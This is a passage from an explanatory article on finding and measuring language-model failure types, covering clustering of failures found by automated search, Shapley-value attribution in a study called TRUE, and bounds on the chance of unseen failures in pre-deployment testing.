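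The narrow search can also create the clusters that HDBSCAN later finds, because it generates close variants of a question the model got wrong, and HDBSCAN looks for dense groups of similar failures. Keeping only one failure from each family of variants would show how many clusters remain. A second check would be to cluster an equal number of correct answers from the same search. If they formed just as many clusters, the count would reflect how ProbeLLM writes questions more than how the model fails.

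### Adding and removing a proposed failure type

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) also intervenes on the proposed categories. A language model first groups problems that need similar reasoning. It then compares wrong solutions with reference solutions, suggests what went wrong, and merges similar suggestions. Yang kept five failure types in each of six problem groups, with two groups each from mathematics, logic and code.

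The next step adds a failure type to problems the model had solved and removes it from problems the model had failed, recomputing the correct answer where necessary. For example, if a model seems to overlook constraints, one can add a constraint to a solved problem or simplify the constraints in a failed one. Because failure types can interact, Yang tests combinations and gives each type *i* a Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint effect that comes from game theory:

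$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *F* is the set of failure types and *v*(*S*) is the model's performance when the types in *S* are present. If there are two types, the error rate might be 10% with neither, 40% with only the first, 20% with only the second and 60% with both. The first type adds 30 points on its own and 40 when the second is already present, so its value is the average, 35 points. The second type's value is 15 points, and together they account for the full rise of 50. Five types have 32 combinations, and each further type doubles that number, so the method works only for short lists.

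The highest value in each group ranged from 0.13 to 0.37. In one group of logic problems, overlooking constraints had a value of 0.25, and in programs with loops, a type called "unconditional update" had 0.27. These names describe plausible causes of failure. The highest value overall, 0.37, was for "area calculation", which describes a kind of problem more than a reason for getting it wrong.

Yang repeated the procedure on samples of 5 to 40 problems. The sets of failure types were fairly stable, with an average Jaccard similarity (the number of shared types divided by the number found in either set) of 0.59 to 1.00. For example, two lists of five that share four types score 0.67. The ranking was much less stable, with an average Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.00 to 0.71. Tau was lower with 40 problems than with 20 in all six groups, although each average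 comes from only three trials. A developer who used the ranking to decide what to fix first could easily get a different answer from another sample.

The study also lacks a placebo, such as a harmless edit of similar size or a failure type borrowed from an unrelated group. A model might have a 70% chance of solving any problem in a group, whatever its details. If it retries the problems after an irrelevant edit, it will solve 70% of those it failed before and fail 30% of those it solved. When these results are compared with the original answers, removing the supposed cause from the failed problems will seem to help and adding it to the solved ones will seem to hurt, even though the cause has no effect. A placebo would show how much of the measured effect arises this way.

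### Failures outside every category

Discovered categories can include weaknesses that nobody had listed, but only if the search finds them several times. HDBSCAN will usually classify a rare failure that appears only once as noise. Active slice discovery, in which a person labels examples to define a group, depends on someone having noticed the first few examples.

Testers can use those single failures to estimate what testing has missed. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 2,000 test sessions reveal eight failure types that each occurred once, the estimated chance that the next session shows a new type is 0.4%.

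A team that recalculates this figure after every session and stops when it looks low will tend to stop too early, because the estimate is sometimes low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) therefore develops an upper bound that holds at all times at once with a chosen probability, so a team can check it as often as it likes. On records of real coding-agent sessions, this bound was tighter than Good–Turing bounds, including one that made no allowance for repeated checking.

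The method can use a fixed taxonomy, or the team can judge whether failures are new as testing proceeds. One of the definitions Li and colleagues suggest counts a failure as new if existing fixes would not address it. Grouping failures by fix comes closer to identifying failure types than grouping them by topic does, because failures with the same cause will often need the same fix.

The guarantee holds only if the test tasks represent the tasks the system will meet after release, or if the team can correct for a known difference between the two. A red team deliberately breaks this condition when it searches adaptively, returning to whatever has worked. The bound therefore suits a separate sample of ordinary use, and it provides little assurance against attackers who change their methods after release. Even for ordinary use, a bound of 0.1% would allow an average of 1,000 sessions in the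 next million to contain a kind of failure that testing never found.
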